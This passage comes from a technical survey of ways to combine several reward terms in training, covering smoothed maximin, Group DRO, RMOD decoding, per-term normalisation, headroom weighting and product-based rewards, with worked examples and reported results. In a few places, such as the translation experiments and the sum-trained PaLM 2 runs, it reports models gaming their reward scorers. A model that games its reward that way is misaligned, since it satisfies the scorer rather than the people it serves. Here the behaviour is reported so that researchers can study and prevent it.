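$$g_\mu(x) = \mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\lambda_i (f_i(x) - z_i^*)/\mu}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the loss of solution $x$ on objective $i$, $z_i^*$ is the ideal value of that loss, and $\lambda_i$ is a preference weight that the developer chooses.

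They prove that the solution with the lowest $g_\mu$ is Pareto optimal whenever all the preference weights are positive. The plain maximum guarantees only weak Pareto optimality unless its solution is unique. The guarantees differ because lowering any single loss lowers $g_\mu$, even if that loss is far from the worst. In the running example, maximin ties B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) with E (0.9, 0.6, 0.6), while the smoothed minimum with $\mu = 0.1$ ranks E (0.528) above B (0.490).

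Another theorem shows that, under mild conditions, every Pareto optimal solution is the method's optimum for some choice of preference weights, provided the temperature is below a certain threshold. If the Pareto front is convex, any temperature works. A weighted sum has no such guarantee when the front is not convex.

Neural network losses are not convex, so the result for them is weaker. Any point where the gradient of $g_\mu$ is zero is Pareto stationary, meaning that some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is also zero. To first order, no small step from such a point improves every objective at once, but a better solution may exist elsewhere.

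A closer approximation to the worst case also takes more steps to optimize. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the true worst case, the temperature $\mu$ must be around $\varepsilon / \log n$ or lower, and the function's curvature is proportional to $1/\mu$. Accelerated gradient methods need about $\sqrt{L/\varepsilon}$ steps on a convex function with curvature $L$. Here $L$ is of order $1/\varepsilon$, so the number of steps is also of order $1/\varepsilon$.

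Lin and colleagues trained one network on several tasks and compared it with a separate network for each task. One dataset, NYUv2, consists of photographs of rooms in which the network labels objects and estimates depth and the orientation of surfaces. On average, the shared network did 8.5% better than the separate networks with the smoothed maximum, 0.9% better with equal weights and 5.7% worse with the plain maximum. On QM9, a set of 11 molecular properties, every shared network did worse than the separate ones, by 58% with the smoothed maximum, 146% with equal weights and 252% with the plain maximum.

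The unsmoothed worst-case rule therefore did worse than averaging the losses on both datasets, while the smoothed rule did better than averaging. The temperature still has to be chosen by trial and error. No single value was best across five engineering design problems, and gradually lowering the temperature during training brought no clear improvement.

### Soft maximin for cautious agents

A related approach comes from research on low-impact agents, which should pursue a goal without damaging side effects. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) pass each reward term through a curve that is steep for bad scores and flatter for good ones, then add the results. The slope of the curve at a term's current score acts as that term's weight.

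| Function | Formula | Slope at −3 | Slope at +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELA | $1 - e^{-x}$ | 20.1 | 0.05 |
| SFELLA | $\ln(x+1)$ if $x > 0$, otherwise $1 - e^{-x}$ | 20.1 | 0.25 |
| LELA | $1 - e^{-x} + x$ | 21.1 | 1.05 |

(A fourth function, SEBA, leaves performance terms unchanged and penalises alignment terms by the square of their shortfall.)

Summing ELA values ranks outcomes the same way as the log-sum-exp minimum at a temperature of 1, because both depend only on the sum of $e^{-x}$ over the terms and both rise as that sum falls. An earlier method called MORE also gives this ranking. ELA's slope is close to zero at high scores, so an agent has little reason to improve a term that already scores well. SFELLA uses a logarithm for positive scores, as the Nash product does, which gives a term at +3 five times as much weight as ELA does.

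Smith and colleagues wanted a score of zero to mean "no better or worse than doing nothing", so they chose ELA, SFELLA and LELA, which all keep the sign of the score. They also wanted to avoid fixed thresholds, because earlier agents that put a safety threshold first sometimes stopped doing anything useful during learning, when the risk of crossing it was too high.

In simple grid worlds, SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded method on three of four tasks and performed equally well after training. It was also less affected when the researchers changed the scale of the objectives. It matched MORE on a foraging task, and when a resource that never ran out was added, SFELLA collected more of it and only slightly less of the original one. These are small tasks with few objectives, so they provide little evidence about how such curves would behave in language-model training.

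The results of these functions depend heavily on which score counts as zero. On the 0-to-1 scale of the running example, every score is positive, SFELLA is nearly linear, and the unsafe output A ranks first (1.55, against 1.52 for C and 1.41 for B). If the developer instead sets 0.5 as the neutral level and counts each tenth as one unit, A has scores of (4, 4, −2) and ranks last with a total of −3.17, against 2.48 for C and 2.08 for B.

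### A game between the policy and the weights

Softmax weights also have an interpretation as one side of a game. An opponent chooses the weights so as to make the weighted sum as low as possible, but pays a charge for making them unequal:

$$m_\mu(r) = \min_{w} \Big[ \sum_i w_i r_i + \mu \sum_i w_i \log w_i \Big]$$

The opponent minimizes over non-negative weights that add up to 1. The softmax weights achieve the minimum, and its value is exactly the smoothed minimum. Without the penalty, the opponent would put all the weight on the lowest term.

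Instead of solving for the weights afresh each time, an algorithm can adjust them a little in every round. The usual rule is the multiplicative update

$$w_k^{(t+1)} = \frac{w_k^{(t)}\, e^{-\eta J_k^{(t)}}}{\sum_j w_j^{(t)}\, e^{-\eta J_j^{(t)}}}$$

where $J_k^{(t)}$ is the policy's average score on term $k$ in round $t$ and $\eta$ is a step size. The policy then takes a training step on the weighted sum. If the average scores stayed at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and $\eta$ were 1, equal starting weights would become (0.188, 0.188, 0.624) after two rounds and (0.0025, 0.0025, 0.995) after ten. These are the softmax weights at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.1. In general the weights depend on each term's total score over all past rounds, so a term that did badly for a long time keeps a high weight for a while after it recovers.

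That delay can make the policy cycle. Suppose the policy switches fully to whichever of the three earlier answers scores best under the current weights: the helpful but dangerous answer X = (1, 0), the refusal Y = (0, 1) or the compromise Z = (0.4, 0.4). X and Y tie for best under equal weights. If the policy picks X, the update moves weight to safety and the policy switches to Y. The scores from Y then restore equal weights, and the cycle starts again. Averaged over the rounds, the policy scores 0.5 on both terms, which is the highest possible minimum of the averages, but in every round it scores 0 on one of them.

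The guarantees for such games usually apply to this average. A developer who keeps only the last checkpoint may deploy the version that always writes X. To use the average, the developer must keep many checkpoints and choose one at random for each prompt, or train a single model to imitate the mixture. Real training takes smaller steps than this example does, which makes the swings smaller but does not guarantee that the last policy is good.

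### Group DRO and perfectly fitted data

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied the multiplicative update to deep image and text classifiers. Their method, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), gives each group of training examples a weight and raises it when the group's loss is high. They found an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group at each step, to be unstable. For convex losses, they prove that averaging the parameters over $T$ steps gives a worst-group loss that approaches the lowest achievable value with an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

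The datasets contained misleading shortcuts. In Waterbirds, most photographs of waterbirds had a water background, and only 56 of 4,795 training examples showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the network had to recognise hair colour, and blond men were rare. In MultiNLI, it had to judge whether one sentence contradicted another, and words such as "never" were more common in contradictions in the training data.

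| Accuracy on the worst group, new examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, tuned | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling of groups, tuned | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO, tuned | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

With the usual settings, Group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. The networks correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group, so every group's loss was close to zero and changing the weights had little effect. A network that fits its training data perfectly minimises both the average loss and the worst group's loss. The failures appeared only on new examples, because the networks generalised badly from the small groups.

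Regularisation changed this. Sagawa and colleagues either penalised large parameters much more strongly than usual or stopped training early, so the networks could no longer fit every training example, and fitting one group better meant fitting another worse. With a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 37.8% with the average loss and 86.7% with Group DRO. They also added a bonus of $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples, because small groups generalise worse. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

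The tuned rows are the fairest comparison because each method was tuned separately. Sampling all groups at equal rates achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but none on MultiNLI, where adaptive weights were 13 points better. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

Language-model training could have the same problem. If a model gets the maximum score on every reward term for its training prompts, maximin and the sum give the same signal, and neither shows which term will fail on new prompts.

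### Adaptive sampling of tasks

Training only on the worst task is unstable and neglects the others. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* adds that the agent's estimates of its performance on the other tasks become unreliable because it stops practising them.

The paper's method, DRATS, therefore charges the opponent for moving away from uniform practice. If $g_i$ is the agent's shortfall from a target on task $i$ and $q_i$ is the probability of practising it, the update simplifies to

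$$q_i^{(t+1)} \propto \big(q_i^{(t)}\big)^{1 - \alpha/\eta}\; e^{\alpha g_i}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $1/\eta$ is the size of the charge. In Group DRO the exponent on the old weight is 1, so the effect of past rounds never fades. Here it is below 1, so old rounds gradually lose their influence, and with steady shortfalls the probabilities settle at softmax weights with temperature $1/\eta$. A minimum probability keeps every task in practice.

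If the target were the agent's own best result, an agent stuck at a low score would appear to have no shortfall. DRATS therefore starts with the highest score that the task's rewards allow as the target, and switches to the best observed score only once the agent succeeds often enough, for example half of the time.

The convergence proof gives an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the worst shortfall, provided the policy's learning algorithm does nearly as well over all rounds as the best fixed policy. Gradient descent satisfies this condition for convex losses, but the condition is not guaranteed to hold for a neural network.

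DRATS changes which tasks the agent practises, not how much each one counts in an update. This approach doesn't carry over directly to reward terms, since every output already gets a score on every term. A developer could still adapt it by sampling more of the prompts on which scores for the neglected term vary.

### Playing the game while the model writes

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, play the game at the time of use, without changing the language model. They first train value functions, one for each objective, which predict from an unfinished text what its final reward will be. For every stretch of text, their algorithm, RMOD, then solves

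$$\max_{\pi} \min_{w}\; \lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(\pi) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $V_g(\pi)$ is the expected reward on objective $g$, and the last part penalises drift from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

For fixed weights, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each continuation $z$ by $e^{\lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(z)}$ and rescales. Substituting this policy leaves a convex problem whose only variables are the weights, one per objective, and solving it takes little compute. In practice, RMOD samples 16 continuations of 16 tokens each, finds the weights by repeated multiplicative updates, keeps the continuation with the highest weighted value, and repeats the process for the next block. A high $\lambda$ concentrates the weights on one objective, and a low $\lambda$ spreads them out.

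The researchers tested RMOD with Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, on prompts that set helpfulness against harmlessness. An answer won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the two scores for the original model's answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD won 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the same procedure with equal weights and 54.6% for GRPO training with equal weights. The advantage of adaptive weights over equal ones was much larger when the researchers scored answers with the reward models RMOD uses, so part of that advantage may be overfitting to those models.

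On a dataset with up to ten values, such as autonomy and compassion, RMOD consistently outperformed equal weights, but the worst-case reward fell for both as the number of values grew. Choosing the weights added less than 5% to the equal-weight procedure's running time. However, sampling so many continuations takes about ten times as long as ordinary generation. Son and colleagues avoid this delay by training a model to imitate RMOD's answers. That model won 57.9% of the time and generates text at normal speed.

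RMOD keeps a single continuation at each step, so it can lose the mixture in the game's solution. If X, Y and Z were equally likely candidates, the solution would weight both terms equally, and RMOD would choose X or Y, each with a weighted value of 0.5, over Z, with 0.4. The user would then see an answer that scores 0 on one term.

### Terms with a large spread dominate GRPO

Under a minimum, a term's level decides whether it influences training. When GRPO trains on a sum, its spread does. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show this by calculating the correlation between each reward term $R_i$ and the advantage:

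$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the term and $\sigma$ is that of the total. For uncorrelated terms the formula reduces to $\sigma_i/\sigma$. If two such terms have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of 5.1, and the terms' correlations with it are 0.20 and 0.98. The model then gets almost no training signal from the first term, even if the developer considers both terms equally important.

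Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, scoring accuracy and readability separately. The readability scores varied more. With ordinary GRPO, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 learned to answer in simple English, and one such answer scored 0.99 for readability. When the target language was Chinese, 69% of its outputs were not in Chinese, up from 15% before training.

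They fix this by standardising each term separately, as Liu and colleagues do in GDPO. If the $K$ terms are uncorrelated, each then has the same correlation with the advantage, $1/\sqrt{K}$. With this change, only 5.6% of the Chinese translations were in the wrong language. GPT-4o-mini preferred the translations to the untrained model's 72% of the time, compared with 33% for ordinary GRPO.

Two further tests suggest that the scale of the terms matters more than this particular way of correcting it. Dividing the terms by fixed standard deviations measured in advance also prevented the hacking. When the researchers added a penalty for the wrong language to the readability scorer, ordinary GRPO recovered to a 71.5% preference rate, closing most of the gap with the new method's 74.0%.

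Equal influence is not always desirable. In a test where a general quality score conflicted with a length target, ordinary GRPO raised quality and sacrificed length, while the new method left both scores almost unchanged from before training. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are unsuitable when one term matters more, as safety may over style, or when one scorer is less reliable. Standardising also gives a nearly constant term as much influence as the others, so scorer noise that would have little effect in a sum can change what the model learns.

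Liu and colleagues also rescale the combined advantages across the whole batch. In five training runs on tool use with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76% to 81%. When GRPO's division by the spread was dropped without any other change, the model produced no correctly formatted outputs.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum of rewards in the numerator and changes only GRPO's divisor, replacing the covariances between terms with correlations. This keeps the developer's weights and the ranking of outputs within each group, but changes how strongly each prompt counts. On programming tasks, its average score was 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points higher than GDPO's at all four model sizes. GDPO's separate normalisation of each term may therefore not be the best way to handle several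 rewards, even if it improves on GRPO.

### Weighting by remaining headroom

Normalisation doesn't stop a model from concentrating on the easiest term. When Liu and colleagues rewarded mathematical answers for being correct and for staying under a length limit, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 updates, while correctness fell at first. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often answers to a hard competition test, AIME, ran over the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. (They got better control by paying the length reward only for correct answers, which is a gate.)

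Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, instead reduce a term's weight as it approaches its maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, first measures how saturated each term is:

$$s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max} - r_k^{\min}}$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the average reward on term $k$ in the current batch and the other two quantities are the lowest and highest rewards possible. The advantage of an output is then

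$$A = \sum_k w_k\,(1 - s_k)^{\gamma}\, A_k$$

before a final rescaling across the batch. $A_k$ is the output's standardised advantage on term $k$, $w_k$ is the developer's own weight, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly headroom counts. At $\gamma = 0$ the method is GDPO.

If length averages 0.95 and correctness 0.4, correctness has 12 times as much headroom. With equal starting weights, correctness gets 1.9 times the weight of length at $\gamma = 0.25$ and 12 times at $\gamma = 1$. This reweighting can reverse an update. Suppose a short, wrong answer has an advantage of +1.5 on length and −1 on correctness. GDPO makes that answer more likely, but SA-MRPO makes it less likely once $\gamma$ exceeds $\ln 1.5 / \ln 12$, or about 0.16.

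The running example shows how $\gamma$ moves the method from the sum's choice to maximin's. Treating A, B and C as the whole batch, with equal starting weights, gives these advantages:

| $\gamma$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **+1.07** | −1.34 | +0.27 |
| 1 | −1.07 | −0.27 | **+1.34** |
| 2 | −1.38 | **+0.95** | +0.44 |

The weights come from batch averages, so they are the same for every output. The method is therefore closer to the minimum of averages than to the average of minimums, and a low score on one output can still go undetected when the average is good.

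Wang and colleagues compared SA-MRPO with GDPO in three set-ups on five mathematics benchmarks. SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of the 15 comparisons, with the largest gain on AIME 2024, from 11.5% to 16.5%. But it produced more over-length answers than GDPO in 10 comparisons, though never more than 1.7% of answers. Each set-up had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

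A further experiment with two or three runs per method gives firmer evidence. On a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, SA-MRPO with $\gamma = 0.75$ averaged 49.9% on four benchmarks, against 42.6% for GDPO, but its answers were longer, at 856 tokens against 487. A higher $\gamma$ improved correctness on problems from the training dataset but lowered the length score, so developers have to trade one against the other. On programming tasks, SA-MRPO passed more tests than GDPO on three of four benchmarks, but its programs crashed at least as often on all four.

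As under maximin, nothing protects a term that has already done well: its weight recovers only after its score has fallen.

The method also assumes that a reward term with headroom can still be improved. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed, arbitrary fraction of answers, regardless of their length. With a fraction of 30%, the length reward could average no more than about 0.7, so training could never use the remaining headroom. The table shows how much correctness each method lost compared with training on clean rewards, which had raised correctness by 10 to 12 points over the untrained model.

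| Method | Points of correctness lost |
|---|---|
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.75$ | 2.1 |
| SAW (weights by relative variability) | 2.3 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 2.7 |
| GDPO | 5.9 |
| DVAO (scales by reward spread) | 10.2 |

When the fraction was 10%, no method lost more than 0.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, but false headroom clearly did not ruin the method here, and weighting by headroom degraded less than GDPO's fixed weights did.

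The test was fairly mild because correctness always had more headroom than the corrupted term. A low-scoring term that can no longer improve is a harder case. Suppose safety is stuck at 0.35 and helpfulness has risen to 0.8. With $\gamma = 1$ and equal starting weights, safety gets a weight of 0.65 and helpfulness gets 0.2, less than a quarter of the total. Helpfulness still receives some training, which it would not under maximin. But once the safety scores are standardised, their noise gets more than three times the weight of helpfulness.

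## Training on a product of terms

A product of terms also gives the lowest term the most weight. The weights depend only on the scores, so they are easy to calculate and need neither a temperature nor an update rule, but they cause problems when a score is close to zero.

### The gradients of the product and its logarithm

With every zero point at 0, the product is $P = r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n$. Its derivative with respect to one term is the product of all the others, and the derivative of its logarithm is one over the term:

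$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial r_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{P}{r_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial \log P}{\partial r_i} = \frac{1}{r_i}.$$

For output A, with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the logarithm gives weights of 1.11, 1.11 and 3.33. The product gives the same weights multiplied by $P = 0.243$, which are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.81. Both sets are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 3, so a small gradient step on either objective goes in the same direction. Safety counts three times as much as helpfulness because its score is a third as high. Raising safety from 0.30 to 0.33 increases the product as much as raising helpfulness from 0.90 to 0.99.

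The sizes of the weights differ sharply as safety approaches zero and the other two terms stay at 0.9:

| Safety score | Logarithm: safety | Logarithm: each other term | Product: safety | Product: each other term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0.009 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.11 | 0.81 | 0 |

As the safety term approaches zero, its weight grows without bound if training maximizes the logarithm of the product. If training maximizes the product itself, the weight on safety stays the same and the gradients for the other terms shrink to zero. When two terms are at zero, the product gives no gradient to any term, because changing any single term leaves the product at zero.

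GRPO uses only the rewards, so the difference appears in the advantages. The two rewards give almost identical advantages for A, B and C alone. But suppose the group also contains a dangerous output H with scores of (0.9, 0.9, 0.001).

| Reward | A | B | C | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | +0.53 | +0.29 | +0.87 | −1.69 |
| Logarithm of the product | +0.57 | +0.53 | +0.63 | −1.73 |

The logarithm gives H a reward of −7.1 and gives A, B and C rewards between −1.5 and −1.3. Dividing by such a large spread makes the values for A, B and C nearly equal, so the model learns to avoid H but learns very little about which of the others is best.

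Using the product as the reward also treats risk differently from using its logarithm. Suppose one policy always produces outputs whose product is 0.25, and another produces 0.28 in 99% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second policy has the higher average product, at 0.277, but its average logarithm is minus infinity because the logarithm of zero is. Training code cannot use an infinite reward, so a developer has to put a floor under the product, and the floor then determines which policy scores higher. With a floor of 0.001, the second policy has the higher average logarithm, at −1.329 compared with −1.386 for the first. With a floor of one in a million, the second policy's average falls to −1.398, below the first's.

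### How the zero point moves the optimum

If term $i$ has its zero point at $z_i$, its weight under the logarithm is $1/(r_i - z_i)$. For output A, raising the zero point for safety from 0 to 0.2 triples the weight on safety, from 3.33 to 10. Lowering the zero point to −1 cuts the weight to 0.77, which is less than the 1.11 on each of the other terms, although safety still has the lowest score.

The zero point also determines where training ends. Suppose helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ trade off one for one, with $h + s = 1$. The product $(h - z_h)(s - z_s)$ is highest where the two weights are equal, which means that both terms are equally far above their zeros:

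$$s = \frac{1 + z_s - z_h}{2}.$$

When both terms have their zero point at 0, the best compromise is a score of 0.5 on each. Raising the zero point for safety to 0.2 raises the safety score to 0.6, and lowering it to −0.4 lowers the score to 0.3. The trained model's safety score changes by half of any change in the zero point.

Lowering all the zeros together makes the product behave more like a sum. For a large shift $Z$, $\log(r_i + Z)$ is approximately $\log Z + r_i/Z$, so every term gets the same weight. In the running example, the unsafe output A overtakes C once the common zero falls below about −0.44. At −1, the products are 4.69 for A, 4.10 for B and 4.59 for C. A developer who adds a constant to every score to remove negative numbers can therefore reintroduce compensation between terms without noticing.

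### Products of pass/fail terms

For pass/fail terms, the product equals the minimum and acts as a logical AND. Let $p_i$ be the probability that an output passes term $i$. If the passes are independent, the average reward and its derivative are

$$J = \prod_i p_i, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p_i} = \prod_{j \neq i} p_j.$$

So an improvement on one term pays in proportion to the chance that the output passes all the others. With pass probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, improving the third term pays 0.81 per unit and improving the first pays 0.27. This is the same preference for the weakest term as before. But when many terms are mediocre, improving any of them pays almost nothing:

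| Every term passes half the time | Two terms | Ten terms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an output passes all of them | 25% | 0.1% |
| Gain in average reward from raising one $p_i$ by 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| The same gain if the reward is the average of the terms | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Chance that 64 outputs include at least one full pass | nearly 100% | 6% |

The product rewards the improvement as much as the average does when there are two terms, but about 50 times less when there are ten. GRPO partly makes up for this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which gives an output an advantage of 7.9 if it is the only one of 64 to pass every term. But about 94% of groups contain no such output and so provide no training signal.

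Real terms are rarely independent. If all ten terms pass the same half of the outputs, that half earns the reward. But in the earlier even mix of dangerous answers and refusals, each of the two terms passes half the outputs, yet their product is always zero and gives no signal. Graded scores help because a product of numbers above zero still distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure.

### Multiplied rewards in flight control

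Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, used graded scores to train the controller of a small racing drone. An earlier system, Neuroflight, had summed five reward terms with coefficients from 1 to a billion. Of dozens of controllers trained that way in simulation, only one could fly the real drone, and it overheated the motors.

The new reward had three kinds of term: following the pilot's commands closely, changing the motor signals smoothly, and keeping thrust near the 34% needed to hover. Each was clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The reward was their geometric mean with a small floor $\epsilon$:

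$$r = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} \min(1,\, r_k + \epsilon)\Big)^{1/K}$$

Setting a positive floor on each term keeps a zero on one term from hiding differences in the others. Taking the root of the product keeps the reward from shrinking as the number of terms grows.

Every controller trained with this reward could fly the drone. They drew 5.9 amps on average, against 22.9 for the Neuroflight controller and 8.1 for a tuned conventional one, and they followed commands slightly more accurately than either. Training took 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours. However, Mysore and colleagues also changed the information the controller receives and the manoeuvres it practises, so the flight results don't isolate the effect of multiplying the reward terms.

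A second experiment came closer to doing so. It used four standard simulated tasks: making two kinds of robot run (Half Cheetah and Ant), swinging a two-part arm upright (Acrobot) and balancing a pendulum. The researchers used three algorithms to train agents on either the sum or the product of the terms, then tested each agent on both measures. In 19 of 24 comparisons, results varied less between training runs when agents were trained on the product. In 13 of those 19, the variation was less than half as large.

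Lower variation does not always mean better performance, though. The algorithm SAC failed completely on Ant when trained on the product, scoring −138 on the additive measure, against 1,300 for agents trained on the sum. Its runs all got stuck in much the same way, so their variation was low, and this failure accounts for two of the 19 favourable comparisons. SAC also failed when trained on a normalised progress reward alone, so the product was probably not the main cause.

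Acrobot gives the cleanest test, since only there did the sum and the product combine identical, untuned terms. The agents trained on the product won under every algorithm, even on the additive measure:

| Acrobot, additive score | DDPG | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 463 | 462 | 513 |
| Trained on the product | 649 | 514 | 736 |

An agent can reach a higher sum by training on something other than the sum. The agents trained on the sum got stuck in poor solutions that satisfied only some of the terms. But on Half Cheetah, two of the three algorithms reached a higher sum by training on it, because the robot ran faster by pushing its joints to their limits.

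El Mabsout, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation*, multiplied the terms inside the training objective. They used DDPG, which trains a network to predict future reward and then follows the gradient of that prediction. They multiplied the predicted reward by three factors for smooth control and took the fourth root, so the derivative of the product enters the update. Each penalty $L$ entered as $w/(w + L)$, which is 1 when there is no penalty and ½ when $L = w$, and never reaches zero. Six controllers trained this way varied much less than six trained on a linear sum and performed as well or better, even though the researchers had searched extensively for good weights for the sum.

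These are control tasks with a few carefully bounded terms. They show that a product can make training more reliable when every term has a meaningful zero point. Scores from language reward models have no such zero point.

### Log-sigmoid rewards

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, found a way to give such reward models a zero. They begin with the goal that the trained model should write what the original model $\pi_0$ would write, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying the original probability of each answer $y$ by the probability that people judge it good:

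$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y).$$

As with RMOD, the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the original model is $\pi \propto \pi_0\, e^{u/\gamma}$, where $u$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. Setting $\gamma = 1$ and comparing the two expressions gives $u = \log p(\text{good} \mid x, y)$.

It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call an answer good on a term if it would beat a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$. If the judgements on different terms are independent for a given answer, the probability that the answer is good on all of them is the product, so the reward becomes

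$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}).$$

Comparing each answer with the reference removes the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add for each prompt. The formula also keeps the weight on a reward model's score from exploding. This weight is the derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$, which is $1 - \sigma(z)$ and never exceeds 1. It is close to 1 when the answer is far worse than the reference, ½ when it is equally good, and close to 0 when it is far better.

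In their example, one answer beats both references with probability 0.9. Another beats the first reference with probability 0.45 and the second with probability 0.99. The raw rewards add up to 4.39 for both answers. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed reward favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

The experiments used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the original model's median answer on both terms. Training on the transformed reward produced more wins than training on the best weighted sum at every distance from the original model. The gap was widest at large distances, where training on the sum led to reward hacking.

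Less hacking explains part of the improvement. To separate the two effects, the researchers also skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 answers from the original model, which leaves less room for hacking. The transformed reward won there too, so combining the terms as an AND helped in its own right. (The measure of success was itself an AND, which suits this method.)

If the reference for helpfulness is low, answers count as helpful enough early, and training then concentrates on harmlessness. In a test on helpfulness alone, using the same curve with the reference fixed at 0 for every prompt did worse than using the untransformed reward.

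### Steeper penalties for harmful answers

Maura-Rivero and colleagues took their transformation from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe how people value a good. The first units are worth an enormous amount and further units less and less. A logarithm meets these conditions, but it explodes near zero. The researchers therefore use it only above a threshold $\tau$ and put a straight line below:

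$$u(r) = \begin{cases} \log(r - \tau + 1) & r > \tau \\ \beta\,(r - \tau) & r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

The full version of the function has another parameter for the curve above the threshold, and a search selected the logarithm. The paper sets $\tau = 0$ and $\beta = 2$ and applies the function only to harmlessness, leaving helpfulness unchanged. The reward is therefore not a Nash product, and below the threshold two extra points of helpfulness still offset one point of harm.

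One version of the small model Gemma 2B was trained on the transformed reward and another on the plain sum, and a larger Gemma model compared their answers. Excluding ties, the version trained on the transformed reward won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. On harmlessness, 55% of all comparisons were ties.

| Transformation of harmlessness | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins |
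|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm above, steeper line below | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| Steeper line below only | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Logarithm above only | 88% | 82% | 7% |

The steeper penalty for harmful answers accounts for most of the method's effect. Adding the logarithm to that penalty makes the model more harmless but somewhat less helpful, and using the logarithm alone makes the model evade questions. The result supports penalising bad scores more heavily, but it provides little evidence about the logarithm that gives the method its name.

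The model trained on the plain sum also picked up some odd habits. When asked what makes up a culture besides food, it added a smiley and repeatedly said it was not a doctor. The model trained on the transformed reward talked about community.

### GTAlign's geometric mean

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare a sum with an actual product in *GTAlign*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on the reward $\sqrt{U L}$, where $U$ is "user welfare" and $L$ is "LLM welfare". Despite their names, both are weighted sums of scores. Half of $U$ is answer quality, and the rest rewards short answers and short reasoning. $L$ consists of answer quality (0.4), length (0.2) and how well the model follows a prescribed form of reasoning (0.4), in which it writes out a table of payoffs before it answers.

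When the reward is the geometric mean $\sqrt{UL}$, its derivative with respect to $U$ is $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{L/U}$, so the lower of $U$ and $L$ gets more weight. On mathematics problems, training on the linear combination gave 0.292 for $U$ and 0.626 for $L$. At those values, the geometric mean would weight $U$ 2.1 times as heavily as $L$. Training on the geometric mean raised $U$ to 0.417 and lowered $L$ slightly, to 0.611.

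| Task | $\sqrt{UL}$: sum → product | Answer score: sum → product |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.426 → 0.500 | 0.419 → 0.498 |
| Writing | 0.554 → 0.590 | 0.725 → 0.762 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.701 → 0.731 | 0.910 → 0.923 |
| Safety | 0.682 → 0.714 | 0.609 → 0.980 |

A model trained on $\sqrt{UL}$ should score higher on $\sqrt{UL}$, so the middle column is weak evidence. The answer scores are better evidence, but the large difference on safety depends on the measure. When Zhu and colleagues counted how often the models behaved correctly on the same kind of prompts, the rates differed by only three percentage points, 94.3% versus 97.3%.

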